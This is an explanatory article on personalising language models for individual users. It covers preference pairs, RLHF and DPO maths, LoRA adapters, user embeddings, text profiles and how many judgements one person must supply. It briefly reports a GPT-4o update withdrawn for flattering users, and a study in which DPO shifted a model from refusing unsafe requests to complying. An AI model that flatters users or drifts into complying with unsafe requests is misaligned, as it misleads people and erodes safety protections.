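# Training an AI model for each person: data, cost, and whether anyone can inspect what it learned

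## What does it mean to personalise a model by training it?

Personalising a language model means making its answers depend on who is asking as well as on what they ask. There are two broad ways to do this. A developer can train the model by collecting a person's choices between answers and adjusting the numbers inside the model until its output fits those choices. Or the developer can leave the model unchanged and give it text about the person with each question. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, call the training method implicit and the text method explicit. Products on the market mostly use the text method, putting information about the user into the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation begins.

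### Weights, preference pairs and an invented user

A language model is a calculation that predicts what text should follow the text it is given. The calculation depends on numbers called weights, and a modern model has billions of them. During training, an algorithm compares the model's predictions with examples and adjusts the weights to make the right continuation slightly more likely. The first stage of training takes weeks or months and an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of data. Personalisation starts from the base model, which is the shared model before anyone adapts it to a particular person. A habit such as politeness comes from a great many weights acting together, so nobody can find it by looking up a single weight.

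Ruth, an invented user, checks facts for a magazine and wants short, blunt answers with sources. She asks whether vitamin C prevents colds, and the system shows her two replies. One is two sentences long, begins with "No" and cites a review of trials. The other is four friendly paragraphs and cites nothing. Ruth picks the short one. The prompt, the two replies and her choice make up a preference pair, the kind of data used in most training on human preferences. The pair doesn't include her reason for choosing. The replies differed in length, tone and sourcing, so only more pairs can show which of these mattered to her.

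*Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) defines the personal version of such data by adding to each pair information about the user who made the choice, such as an identifier. Without that information, Ruth's choices can't be distinguished from anyone else's. This is pooled training, in which one model learns from many people's choices without any record of who made each one.

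Some months later, Ruth no longer wants blunt answers. She has begun forwarding answers to junior colleagues, who react badly to the blunt ones. She still wants answers to be short and sourced.

### Why one model for everyone can suit nobody

Developers usually use preference pairs to train a reward model, a second model that learns to score how much people will like an answer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains the language model to earn high scores. A single score is a problem when people disagree. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example, in which one user prefers a formal reply to a casual one and another prefers the reverse. Suppose each picks their favourite style 95 times in 100. The pooled record then shows an even split, and a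 reward model that fits it must give both styles about the same score, even though both users have strong preferences.

Li and colleagues proved that, for answers several people have judged, an ordinary reward model reproduces the share of votes, and that this misrepresents the smaller group more than the larger one. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, imagines that 60% of annotators prefer direct answers and 40% prefer careful caveats. If everyone's preference is firm, the pooled estimate of a 60% preference for directness is off by 40 percentage points for someone who likes directness and by 60 points for someone who likes caveats. With a 90/10 split, the errors are 10 and 90 points.

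A model fitted to majority preferences can suit hardly anyone, because most people are in the minority about something. Gârbacea points to users who differ from the majority on formality, detail and style at the same time. If each of those three preferences split 60/40, independently of the others, only about 22% of people would be in the majority on all three (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6). With ten such preferences, the figure would fall below 1%. Real preferences are not independent, so these figures are only illustrative, but the share does shrink as preferences are added.

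Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, consider a question on which 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% the other. A system that has only the pooled score can always give the majority's answer, which disappoints 49% of people every time, or alternate in proportion to the votes, which disappoints everyone about half the time. If the system learns who is asking before it chooses, and each person's preference is firm, it can give everyone the answer they want.

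*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that the Bradley–Terry model, the standard formula linking scores to choices, can fit each person perfectly and still fail to fit their pooled choices. For example, one user might prefer answer A to B 88% of the time, B to C 88% of the time, and A to C 98% of the time, while a second user is indifferent among all three. The formula fits each user. Pooled, they prefer A to B 69% of the time, B to C 69% and A to C 74%. But a single set of scores that matches the two 69% figures has to predict 83% for A over C. More data from the same two people would not close that gap.

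Pooled training still makes sense for some matters. Li and colleagues accept that uniform preferences are a reasonable assumption for matters such as factuality and safety, and Barreto and colleagues show that where people agree, a model that ignores who is speaking needs fewer examples to learn equally well. A pooled model can also adapt a little, because people with different tastes tend to ask different questions and the model can respond to those differences. The case for personalising is strongest on matters like Ruth's, where neither preference is an error. OpenAI reached a similar view in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025), after withdrawing an update that had made ChatGPT too flattering. It wrote that with 500 million people using the product each week, "a single default can't capture every preference".

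Between training one model for everybody and one for each person, a developer can train a model for a group of similar users, which Zhang, Rossi and colleagues call a persona in *Personalization of Large Language Models* (2024). A persona model fits each user less closely than a model of their own would, but it works for people who have supplied little data.

### Where the information about a person sits

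Surveys often sort personalisation methods by when the adaptation happens or which technique produces it. For users who want to know what a system has concluded about them, it is more useful to sort the methods by where they store those conclusions.

| Where the information sits | What is particular to one person | Can that person read it? |
|---|---|---|
| All the weights | A complete copy of the model | No |
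| An adapter | A small file of added weights | No |
| A user embedding | A short list of learned numbers | No |
| A scoring model used while answering | The importance of each of several shared scores | Partly, if the scores have reliable names |
| Text given to an unchanged model | A profile, or items from the person's history | Yes, if the provider shows it |

The most thorough method is to fine-tune every weight on one person's data, which produces a private copy of the whole model. Guan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Personalized Alignment*, say that keeping such a copy for each user takes a prohibitive amount of computation. The copy is also hard to inspect. An engineer could subtract the old weights from the new ones, but would get billions of small unlabelled differences, with Ruth's dislike of padding somewhere among them. AI models have begun to recover structure from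 raw weights, according to *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026), though the weights came from small networks that sort pictures or play games. That is still some way from finding one person's taste in prose.

An adapter is a set of added weights, much smaller than the base model, that changes the model's behaviour while its original weights stay frozen. The common kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), stores the change to a large grid of weights as the product of two thin grids. Changing every weight in a 4,000 by 4,000 grid independently takes 16 million numbers, whereas two thin grids of 4,000 by 8 take 64,000. In *Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning*, Tan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) train one adapter per user on that user's own history and plug it in when the user asks something. Each adapter is typically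 less than 1% of the size of the base model. They also argue that a person could hold the adapter privately instead of sending a history to a central service with every request. That is an advantage, but owning the adapter wouldn't let the owner read what it had learned, because it is a large collection of unlabelled numbers.

A user embedding is smaller still. It is a short list of learned numbers that represents one person and that a shared model receives as input. A language model turns each word or word-piece (a token) into a list of numbers. The user embedding is the same kind of list, but it is learned directly in training and doesn't correspond to any word. In the version that Kirk and colleagues built, following the design of Li and colleagues, each user's embedding takes up the space of ten tokens in front of the prompt. The software computes it by mixing components that all users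 share, so only how much of each component goes into her embedding is specific to Ruth. New users get a generic embedding. Training adjusts the embeddings and the model's weights together, on everybody's data, so some of what the system learned from Ruth may also end up in the shared weights.

Li and colleagues value this design because it can capture preferences that people show in their choices but never put into words. That also makes the embedding hard to inspect, since it may not correspond to any sentence.

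Developers can also personalise a scoring model and keep the language model the same for everyone. In best-of-N sampling, the simplest method, the language model drafts several answers, a scorer estimates how much Ruth would like each, and the system shows her the one with the highest score. Other methods act while the model is writing. *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes scorers that change the probability of each token, and *T-POP* (2025) lists methods that change the model's internal state instead.

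Developers can avoid training a separate scorer for every user by sharing several scoring functions across users and learning only how much each one matters to each person. Guan and colleagues set out a version with named dimensions, where each preference runs from −1 for strong dislike to 1 for strong liking. Suppose Ruth's preferences are 0.9 for brevity, 0.8 for bluntness and 0.7 for sources. A curt draft rates 0.8, 0.9 and 0.5 on those dimensions, and a tactful draft rates 0.7, −0.6 and 0.5. Multiplying each rating by Ruth's preference and adding the results gives 1.79 for the curt draft and 0.50 for the tactful one. If Ruth later changes her mind about bluntness, she can see which number to change and lower it to −0.3. The tactful draft then wins by 1.16 to 0.80.

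That legibility depends on the shared scores being named correctly. Lee and colleagues suggest that the scores might measure conciseness, formality and empathy, but in their method the scores start at random values and training adjusts them to best predict people's choices, so no score is guaranteed to measure bluntness, for example. Xie and colleagues list limited transparency as a weakness of scorers that guide writing. And if the developer uses the personal scorer to train the language model, which Lee and colleagues also allow, the person's preference is again stored in the language model's weights.

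The last route gives the model information about the person as text, through a profile or retrieval. A profile is a readable text or structured record of a person's preferences. Ruth's might read, "Keep answers short. Be blunt. Cite sources." In retrieval, software searches a person's past messages or documents for items relevant to the current question and adds them to the prompt. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025) warn in *A Survey of Personalized Large Language Models* that compressing a person's history into a profile can lose information. Retrieval keeps the original wording but can fetch the wrong items.

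Text is the only one of these forms that Ruth could read without special tools, and she can delete a single line when she changes her mind. But a provider may write a profile and never show it to her, and reading it would show her only what the model received, not how the model used it. A profile also can't include everything, because, as Guan and colleagues observe, people are often unwilling to state their preferences, unable to express them or unaware of them. Gârbacea adds that prompts can steer a model's surface behaviour but do not easily change how it reasons, and recommends combining text for the immediate context with training for stable tastes.

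### Cost, quality and control

The choice between these routes depends on three questions. The first is how much effort and money each one takes. The person has to make the choices that the model learns from, and somebody has to pay for the computing, the storage and the longer prompts. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) recommends training mainly where there is enough data and the benefit of customisation justifies the extra resources. Whether Ruth meets those conditions depends on how many pairs she would have to judge before a model could distinguish her taste for brevity from her taste for bluntness.

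Quality means whether people like the answers better. A model trained on Ruth's choices might beat the base model only because the training taught it what people in general like. Her model must also beat a model trained on many people's pooled choices, and the base model with a good profile of her in its prompt, to show that the personal part helps.

Control covers whether Ruth can find out what the system has inferred about her, correct it, and check that the correction worked. Her change of mind is a good test because it is small and specific. She no longer wants blunt answers, but she still wants short ones with sources. Suppose she chose the blunter answer in 200 pairs, and has since chosen the gentler one in 20. An adapter trained from scratch on all 220 pairs, weighted equally, would still learn that she likes bluntness, because the old pairs outnumber the new ones ten to one. The developer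 could discard the old pairs, but they are also the evidence that she likes short answers with sources. With a profile, she deletes two words, and the only thing left to test is whether the model then behaves differently.

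## How do RLHF and DPO learn from one person's choices?

RLHF and direct preference optimisation (DPO) both use a formula to turn each of Ruth's choices into a small adjustment of a model's weights. RLHF does this in two stages, first training a reward model on her choices and then using it to train the AI model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, which needs only one stage. Both methods start from the Bradley–Terry model of how people choose.

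### From choices to scores

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that a person has a hidden score, or reward, for every answer. The chance that she prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

The logistic function, σ, turns any difference in reward into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. So if Ruth's reward for the two-sentence reply about vitamin C is 1 higher than her reward for the four-paragraph one, the formula predicts that she would pick the short reply 73 times in 100. The formula allows for slips and moods, so a single choice is only evidence of a preference.

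The predicted choice between two answers depends only on the difference between their rewards. Rewards of 1 and 0 predict the same choices as rewards of 101 and 100, so comparing answers to the same question never shows whether Ruth likes a particular answer about vitamin C more than a particular answer about tax. *PerSPL* (2026), a method for learning personal reward models from few comparisons, works around this by centring the scores within each pair, which makes scores for different prompts easier to compare.

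A 1947 theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gives conditions under which a single number can represent a person's preferences. One condition is that someone who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. *Lecture 8* of the RLHF Book's online course lists reasons why these conditions mostly fail for people judging a model's answers. Their preferences drift, as Ruth's did when she changed her mind about bluntness, and depend on context and wording. They are also sometimes circular, and have several dimensions that the reward reduces to one.

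### RLHF step by step

RLHF usually begins with a model that developers have fine-tuned on examples of good answers. This model writes two answers to each prompt, and a person picks one.

The developers then fit a reward model to the choices. It is often a copy of the language model with an extra layer that outputs one number, the score, instead of the next word. Training reduces a loss, which is a measure of how badly the scores predict the choices:

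reward-model loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

With the natural logarithm, the loss for a pair is 0.31 if the reward model scores the reply Ruth chose 1 point above the other, and 1.31 if it scores her choice 1 point below. Training adjusts the reward model's weights to lower the average loss over all the pairs.

In the last stage, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. No person has to judge these answers. The algorithm tries to maximise the following quantity, averaged over the answers y that the model writes:

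r(y) − β · log(p(y) / q(y))

p(y) is the probability that the model in training gives to the answer, and q(y) is the probability that the reference model gives to it. The reference model is a copy of the language model, frozen before this stage. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new model has moved from the old one, and β sets how strongly training penalizes that movement.

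Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model learned from answers that the starting model was likely to write, so its scores are less reliable for very different text. Without the penalty, the language model could also keep giving the same high-scoring answer.

### How DPO removes the reward model

Reinforcement learning is the expensive and unstable part of this process. Rafailov and colleagues avoid it by solving the RLHF objective analytically. Their derivation has four steps, which the RLHF Book's *Lecture 6* also follows: find the best model for a given reward, rearrange the result to express the reward in terms of the model, substitute that into the Bradley–Terry formula, and obtain the loss from the result.

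For one prompt, dividing the objective by −β turns a quantity to maximise into one to minimise, the average of log(p(y)/q(y)) − r(y)/β. The two terms combine into a single logarithm, log(p(y) / [q(y) · exp(r(y)/β)]). The expression in square brackets is almost a probability distribution, but its values over all possible answers add up to some total Z instead of 1. Dividing it by Z gives a proper distribution, b:

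b(y) = q(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The quantity to minimise is now the KL divergence between p and b, minus log Z. Z depends only on the reference model and the rewards, so training can't change it. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best possible model is b.

Suppose the reference model can give only the two vitamin C replies and gives the short one 20% of the time. Ruth's reward is 1 for the short reply and 0 for the long one, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model. With β at 1, the best model gives the short reply 40% of the time. With the same rewards, lowering β to 0.5 raises this to 65%, and lowering it to 0.1 raises it to 99.98%.

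For a real model, Z is a sum over every text the model could write, so nobody can calculate it exactly. But the formula also works in reverse:

r(y) = β · log(b(y)/q(y)) + β · log Z

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. Both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same β · log Z, and it disappears in the subtraction. Putting p, the model in training, in the place of b gives the DPO loss for one pair:

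DPO loss = −log σ(β · log(p(chosen)/q(chosen)) − β · log(p(rejected)/q(rejected)))

This is the reward model's loss with a different expression for the reward. Each logarithm, or log-ratio, measures how much more or less likely an answer has become since training began. The margin is β times the difference between the two log-ratios, and it has the same role as the gap between two rewards. The function σ turns the margin into the probability that the person picks the chosen answer, and −log turns that probability into a loss, which is near zero when the probability is near 1.

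Each extra token multiplies an answer's probability by another number below 1, so almost any two-sentence reply is more probable than almost any four-paragraph one, whatever Ruth thinks of them. Dividing by the reference model's probabilities corrects for this, because the log-ratios then measure only how much each answer's probability has changed from the reference model's.

DPO needs no separate reward model and doesn't generate text during training, which makes it attractive for repeating the training for each user. It also performed well in the original tests, on models of up to 6 billion weights. Rafailov and colleagues had GPT-4 compare each method's summaries of Reddit posts with summaries written by people. GPT-4 chose DPO's summaries 61% of the time and those from the usual reinforcement learning algorithm 57% of the time. When human judges compared the two methods directly, they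 preferred DPO's summaries 58% of the time.

### A worked example

Suppose training on Ruth's vitamin C pair is partly complete and β is 0.1. The log-ratio is +2 for the short reply she chose and −3 for the long one she rejected, so the short reply is now about 7.4 times as likely as it was at the start, and the long one is about a twentieth as likely. The log-ratios differ by 5, so the margin is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. The modelled probability that Ruth picks the short reply is σ(0.5), or 62%, and the loss is −log(0.622) = 0.474.

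| Situation | Log-ratio, chosen | Log-ratio, rejected | β | Margin | Modelled probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 50% | 0.693 |
| Ruth's pair, partly trained | +2 | −3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 62% | 0.474 |
| The same changes in the wrong direction | −3 | +2 | 0.1 | −0.5 | 38% | 0.974 |
| Ruth's pair with a higher β | +2 | −3 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 92% | 0.079 |

The short reply becomes seven times as likely, but that change is spread over many tokens. If the reply has 50 tokens, a log-ratio of +2 averages 0.04 per token, so each token becomes about 4% more likely on average. The last row shows how β limits how far the model moves. With β at 0.5, the same small change already accounts for Ruth's choice almost completely, so training has little further effect.

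The next update raises the probability of the short reply and lowers that of the long one. The update is weighted by the probability that the model currently gives to the wrong choice, which is 38% in this example. If the model had ranked the pair in the wrong order, the weight would be 62%, and for a pair with a margin of 5 it would be below 1%. Training therefore concentrates on the pairs that the model still gets wrong. Rafailov and colleagues also tried a simpler method without this weighting, and some of its summaries were little more than the word "when" repeated dozens of times.

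### When training stops, and where the probability goes

According to *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), a DPO step raises an answer's probability when the answer's true win rate is higher than the rate the current model implies. If Ruth would choose the short reply 80% of the time over many repeats, training should settle at a margin of about 1.4. But she judged the pair only once, so the short reply wins every time in the data, and the margin can keep growing with each pass through the data. Kirk and colleagues used a single pass.

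The update pushes the chosen answer's probability up, but it can still end up lower than before. The loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios, so it also falls when both answers become less likely, provided the rejected one drops faster. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) introduced the term "likelihood displacement" for a drop in the chosen answer's probability. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports an example from GPT-2 Medium, a small and old model, trained on 100 pairs for a thousand passes. The average log-probability of the chosen answers fell from −247 to −308, and that of the rejected answers from −259 to −437.

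The effect also appears in runs much shorter than a thousand passes. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) tracks the probability of ten preferred summaries over four passes of training with an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model. All ten steadily became less probable under DPO, but not under an altered loss designed to prevent this.

When both answers lose probability, other text gains it. In one experiment in *Unintentional Unalignment*, a model was trained to refuse unsafe requests, but probability moved from the preferred refusals to answers that complied. Displacement can be harmless, since the probability may go to answers that mean much the same as the preferred one. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), which combined DPO with ordinary training on the chosen answers, those answers lost very little probability, but there was no run with DPO alone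 for comparison. For Ruth, displacement would make the reply she picked less likely and some reply she had never seen more likely.

### Training on one person's pairs

None of these formulas specifies whose choices the model is fitted to. Xie and colleagues define the goal of personalization as finding a separate policy, or way of choosing answers, for each user that earns the highest average reward by that user's standard.

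One way to reach this goal is to fit a separate reward model to each person's pairs, using the same loss. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared this method with several others and found it a strong baseline. In theory it gives the best possible fit, provided the person supplies enough pairs. In one data set of eight simulated users, one user agreed with the majority vote only a third of the time. That user's own reward model preserved preferences that the pooled model failed to capture. Running the reinforcement learning stage with each personal reward model would produce a separate language model for each person.

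Another way is to run DPO on one person's pairs and store the result in an adapter. In symbols, with W for a grid of the base model's weights, B and A for the two thin grids of a LoRA adapter, and s for a fixed scale:

W′ = W + s · BA

*Small Is Enough* (2026) uses adapters of this kind to rewrite AI-edited text in a user's own style, though they learn from the user's writing rather than from preference pairs. An adapter's product BA normally starts at zero, so the adapted model begins as an exact copy of the base model. In DPO, the developer can switch the adapter off and use the base model as the reference model, without keeping a second copy.

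*The Value Axis* (2026) describes 50 adapters for the model Qwen3-8B, each trained with DPO (β = 0.1) to prefer one arbitrary object, such as a bolt cutter. When choosing among four or five objects, the base model picked the target 27% of the time and the adapted models picked it 88% of the time. DPO can therefore train a separate preference into each adapter, but a preference for one object is much easier to learn than Ruth's taste in prose.

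DPO can train on a person's preference pairs without that person sharing them. In *Personalized Federated Direct Preference Optimization via LoRA Adapters* (2026), a server sends a shared model to five clients, and each client combines it with a private adapter and runs DPO on its own 120 pairs. The comparison with other methods measures accuracy on the training pairs, so it doesn't show how well the adapters would predict new choices.

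### Personalized RLHF

The user embeddings described earlier come from Personalized RLHF, a framework that Li and colleagues developed. Its version of DPO, called P-DPO, adds up two losses for every pair:

P-DPO loss = −α · log σ(personal margin) − (1 − α) · log σ(generic margin)

Both margins are DPO margins computed from the same two answers. For the personal margin, the model in training receives the embedding of the user who made the choice. For the generic margin, it receives a generic embedding shared by all users. The reference model receives neither embedding. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the personal part counts and doesn't depend on the user.

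Suppose α is 0.5, β is 0.1 and the pair is again Ruth's. With her embedding, the log-ratios are +2 for the short reply and −3 for the long one, so the loss is 0.474, as before. With the generic embedding, they are +0.5 and +1.5, because many other users like long replies. The generic margin is −0.1, the modelled probability that the short reply is preferred is 48%, and the loss is 0.744. Because α is 0.5, the loss for the pair is the average of the two, 0.609. Training on this pair moves both embeddings towards the short reply, but other people's pairs move the generic embedding back, so it ends up reflecting what users have in common.

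Li and colleagues describe two ways to build the personal embedding. In the simpler one, each user has an offset that the software adds to the generic embedding. The other is the mixture of shared components, in which each user has K weights for K components:

embedding of user i = w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + … + w_K V_K

Here V₁ to V_K are the shared components, and the weights w belong to user i. If Ruth's weights were 0.6 for one component, 0.4 for another and zero for the rest, her embedding would be 0.6 times the first plus 0.4 times the second, added number by number. Kirk and colleagues used ten components, each as long as ten tokens, and set α and β to 0.5. A token in their base model, Llama 3.1 8B, is a list of 4,096 numbers, so each component has 40,960 numbers and all ten have about 410,000. Ruth's own part would be ten weights, one for each component.

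A small set of components can't separate people well. Li and colleagues tested this on about 23,000 comparisons of Reddit post summaries from ten annotators. They replaced the annotators' real choices with simulated ones, so that seven always preferred the longer summary and three always preferred the shorter. Ordinary DPO predicted 59% of these choices correctly overall, but only 25% for the three who preferred short summaries. P-DPO with five components reached 91% overall and 95% for those three. With only two components, it fell to 73% overall and 51% for the three, about the same as guessing. The test shows that P-DPO can separate users with opposed preferences, but real tastes are less consistent than a rule about length, so we can't tell from these figures how well it would do with Ruth.

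New users get the generic embedding, which makes the model behave much like one trained with ordinary DPO. In the same simulation, both models predicted about 55% of the choices of annotators who were not in the training data. Setting α to 1, which removes the generic loss, raised accuracy for the ten known annotators from 91% to 94% but made accuracy for new annotators fluctuate wildly during training.

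The same two-part loss can train a reward model instead of a language model. The reward model can receive the person's embedding in front of its input, as before. Or it can compute a score by multiplying each number in the embedding by the matching number in its internal summary of the answer, then adding the results. Either way, one shared reward model provides a different scoring function for each person.

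All these methods learn which answer a person chose, but not the reason. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) describes the person as having a hidden reward for each answer, while the data show only which of two answers has the higher reward, not by how much. This missing information also makes it hard to find out later what the model has learned.

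In the simulation with Reddit summaries, the P-DPO model wrote nothing at all for the three annotators who always preferred the shorter summary. The training data contained no empty summaries, but Li and colleagues count the result as correct. If someone picks the shorter text every time, the Bradley–Terry model implies an infinite reward gap in favour of the shorter one, and the shortest possible text is empty. Ruth also keeps picking the shorter reply, and unless some of her pairs include a reply that is too short, her choices don't show that she still wants an answer.

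## How many judgements must one person supply?

Suppose a system shows Ruth pairs of answers that differ only in bluntness and counts how often she picks the blunter one. If she doesn't care, she will pick it about half the time. The more she cares, the fewer pairs the system will need to rule out luck.

Statisticians usually accept a 5% risk of finding a preference, in either direction, where none exists. They also want an 80% chance of detecting a real one. If Ruth picks the blunter answer in a share p of such pairs, the standard approximation for the number of pairs is:

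n = [1.96 · √(0.5 · 0.5) + 0.84 · √(p · (1 − p))]² / (p − 0.5)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. For a 60/40 preference, the sum in brackets is 0.98 + 0.41, and n is about 194. An 80/20 preference needs about 20 pairs and a 55/45 preference about 780. Halving a preference's distance from 50/50 roughly quadruples the number of pairs needed. Even 194 pairs show little more than the direction of the preference, because the estimate of the 60% still has a margin of error of about 7 points.

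### Why real choices need more

That calculation assumes that the two answers in each pair differ only in bluntness, which wasn't true of Ruth's vitamin C pair. If the blunt answer in her pairs is always the shorter one too, no number of pairs will show whether she is responding to bluntness or length. Even when traits vary independently, testing many of them can produce false positives. With ten traits and a 5% risk on each, the chance of finding at least one preference she doesn't have is 40%. Lowering the risk to 0.5% per trait reduces that chance to about 5%, but raises the number of pairs needed from 194 to 330.

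Mixing judgements from different contexts can hide a preference completely. Suppose Ruth prefers blunt answers 80% of the time when a question is for herself, and gentle answers 80% of the time when it is for her colleagues. If half her questions are of each kind, she will choose blunt answers 50% of the time overall, as if she had no preference. The system has to distinguish the two kinds of question, and it needs about 20 clean pairs of each.

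Some choices will also be careless. *Users as Annotators* (2025) points out that a company can monitor annotators it hires, but casual users may choose between two models' answers at random. It therefore proposes inferring each user's attentiveness from their past choices. If half of Ruth's choices were random, her 80/20 preference would look like 65/35, and detecting it would take about 85 pairs instead of 20.

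### How accuracy grows with data

Predicting Ruth's choice between two ordinary answers means learning all her relevant traits at once. Dong and colleagues measured how well eight methods do this, using three data sets:

- P-SOUPS has six simulated users with opposed tastes in expertise, informativeness and style. At least one user disagrees with the others on every pair.
- Reddit TL;DR has real choices between summaries of Reddit posts, from the five annotators who judged the most. They disagree on 49% of pairs.
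- Personal-LLM uses eight existing reward models as stand-ins for people. They disagree on 87% of pairs, though usually only one or two of the eight dissent.

The simplest methods were a pooled model, a separate model for each person, and an existing reward model with no further training. Two more trained a shared model, one giving it the user's identifier as text and the other a user embedding, as in Personalized RLHF. Another inferred a hidden description of the user from that user's pairs. Of the last two, one put the user's three most relevant past choices in a prompt, and the other, group preference optimisation (GPO), trained a small extra network to predict choices from a few examples.

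The table gives the percentage of choices that four of the methods predicted correctly. The training sizes appear to be per person, since 35,000 is about a fifth of the TL;DR data.

| Data set | Training pairs | Existing model | Pooled | Separate | Shared, with user embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | 1,000 | 51 | 50 | 74 | 55 |
| | 10,000 | 51 | 50 | 79 | 83 |
| | 50,000 | 51 | 49 | 80 | 86 |
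| Personal-LLM | 1,000 | 62 | 68 | 74 | 74 |
| | 10,000 | 62 | 73 | 81 | 82 |
| | 100,000 | 62 | 74 | 86 | 88 |
| TL;DR | 1,000 | 65 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| | 10,000 | 65 | 60 | 61 | 66 |
| | 35,000 | 65 | 64 | 62 | 68 |

Separate models beat the pooled one at every data size when the users were simulated, but with real annotators they never matched the existing reward model, even after 35,000 pairs. Simulated users are much easier to learn from because they never contradict themselves. Putting past choices in the prompt did no better than guessing on any data set, which Dong and colleagues attribute to the limits of their 7-billion-weight model. They used Llama 2, from 2023, so the result is weak evidence about how well prompting works with current models.

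They then tried adding new users to Personal-LLM with only 30, 100 or 300 pairs each. The pooled model predicted 74% of the new users' choices without using any of those pairs. Training it further on each new user's own pairs lowered this to 71%, 73% and 72% respectively. Using the model of the most similar existing user gave 73% to 75%. GPO, which had already learned from other users how to generalise from a few examples, reached 83% with 30 pairs and 85% with 100. A separate model trained on a full data set also reached 85%.

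Personal training may also damage what a model already does well. Dong and colleagues retrained a reward model and tested it on RewardBench, which checks whether a reward model prefers safe answers and correct reasoning. They report losses of up to 20% on safety and reasoning, which they call a "personalization tax", but their detailed results show that pooled training did more harm. On P-SOUPS, the safety score fell from 92% to 82% with separate models and to 70% with the pooled one. The reasoning score fell from 84% to 77% with separate models and to 58% with the pooled one. On TL;DR, the separate models lost nothing on either test. The likelier cause of the damage is fine-tuning on narrow data about style, which any method would have to guard against.

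### Room for personalisation

Dong and colleagues explain the differences between data sets by their "room for personalization", the gap between how well a pooled model predicts a person's choices and how consistent that person is. If a pooled model predicts 80% of Ruth's choices and she would repeat 90% of them, training a model for her could improve accuracy by up to about 10 percentage points.

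On TL;DR, the majority's choice matches each annotator's 81% to 87% of the time. Nobody measured how consistent these annotators are, but Dong and colleagues think human consistency probably doesn't exceed 0.9, judging from the reliability of survey answers. If so, separate models could beat an ideal pooled model by at most 3 to 9 points. On P-SOUPS, the majority matches each user only 51% to 59% of the time, and the simulated users are perfectly consistent, so separate models could gain more than 40 points. At the largest training sizes, separate models beat the pooled model by 31 points on P-SOUPS and lost to it by 2 on TL;DR.

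A model can, however, predict a person's choices more reliably than the person repeats them. If Ruth picks the short answer 80% of the time, with no pattern to the exceptions, two of her choices agree only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), but a model that always predicts the short answer is right 80% of the time. *The shape of individual differences in judgment* (2026) found something similar in judgements of images. For faces, individual models improved on the population model by only 0.02 to 0.04 in correlation, but their predictions still exceeded the raters' own split-half reliability, which measures how well one half of a person's ratings agrees with the other.

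### What people supply in practice

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) reports 68,371 ratings from 1,500 people, who rated replies from 21 models in live conversations. The average person gave about 46 ratings in a session that took 70 minutes, including a survey. These ratings yield at most about 45 pairs per person. By the calculation above, that would be enough to detect one 80/20 preference if every pair were clean, but far too few to detect a 60/40 one.

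Annotators can supply far more judgements than most people would give to improve their own chatbot. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) excludes annotators with few judgements, which leaves 40 who judged about 3,750 pairs of Reddit summaries each.

Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, tested whether a reward model can learn anything personal from realistic amounts of data. Their model adds a personal term to a shared one, so they could measure the personal term's contribution by switching it off. They used PRISM and 200 users of Community Alignment, a larger data set in which those users had a median of 225 pairs each. On Community Alignment, switching off the personal terms changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. The result was the same when they looked only at people with at least 200 or 250 pairs. For new users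 with 5 to 50 pairs, adding a personal term never beat the shared model, and with 5 pairs it lowered accuracy by about 1 percentage point.

The method can find preferences when they are strong and simple. When Eldagla and colleagues added an artificial preference to the PRISM data, with two groups of users wanting opposite things, accuracy rose from 54% to 83% with no extra pairs per person. So a shortage of data isn't the whole explanation. Real preferences may be too weak for the method to detect, or may not take the form it assumes.

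A language model can also use a person's judgements as examples in a prompt, with no training. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) compares predictions made from a person's own examples with predictions made from other people's. For judgements of harmlessness, the person's own examples gave no advantage with one example and a 4-point advantage with eight (50% against 46%). For helpfulness, the advantage was 4 to 5 points however many examples were used. The individual signal is therefore real but small. On harmlessness, always guessing the person's most common label did about as well as using their own examples.

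### Does a separate reward model need thousands of examples?

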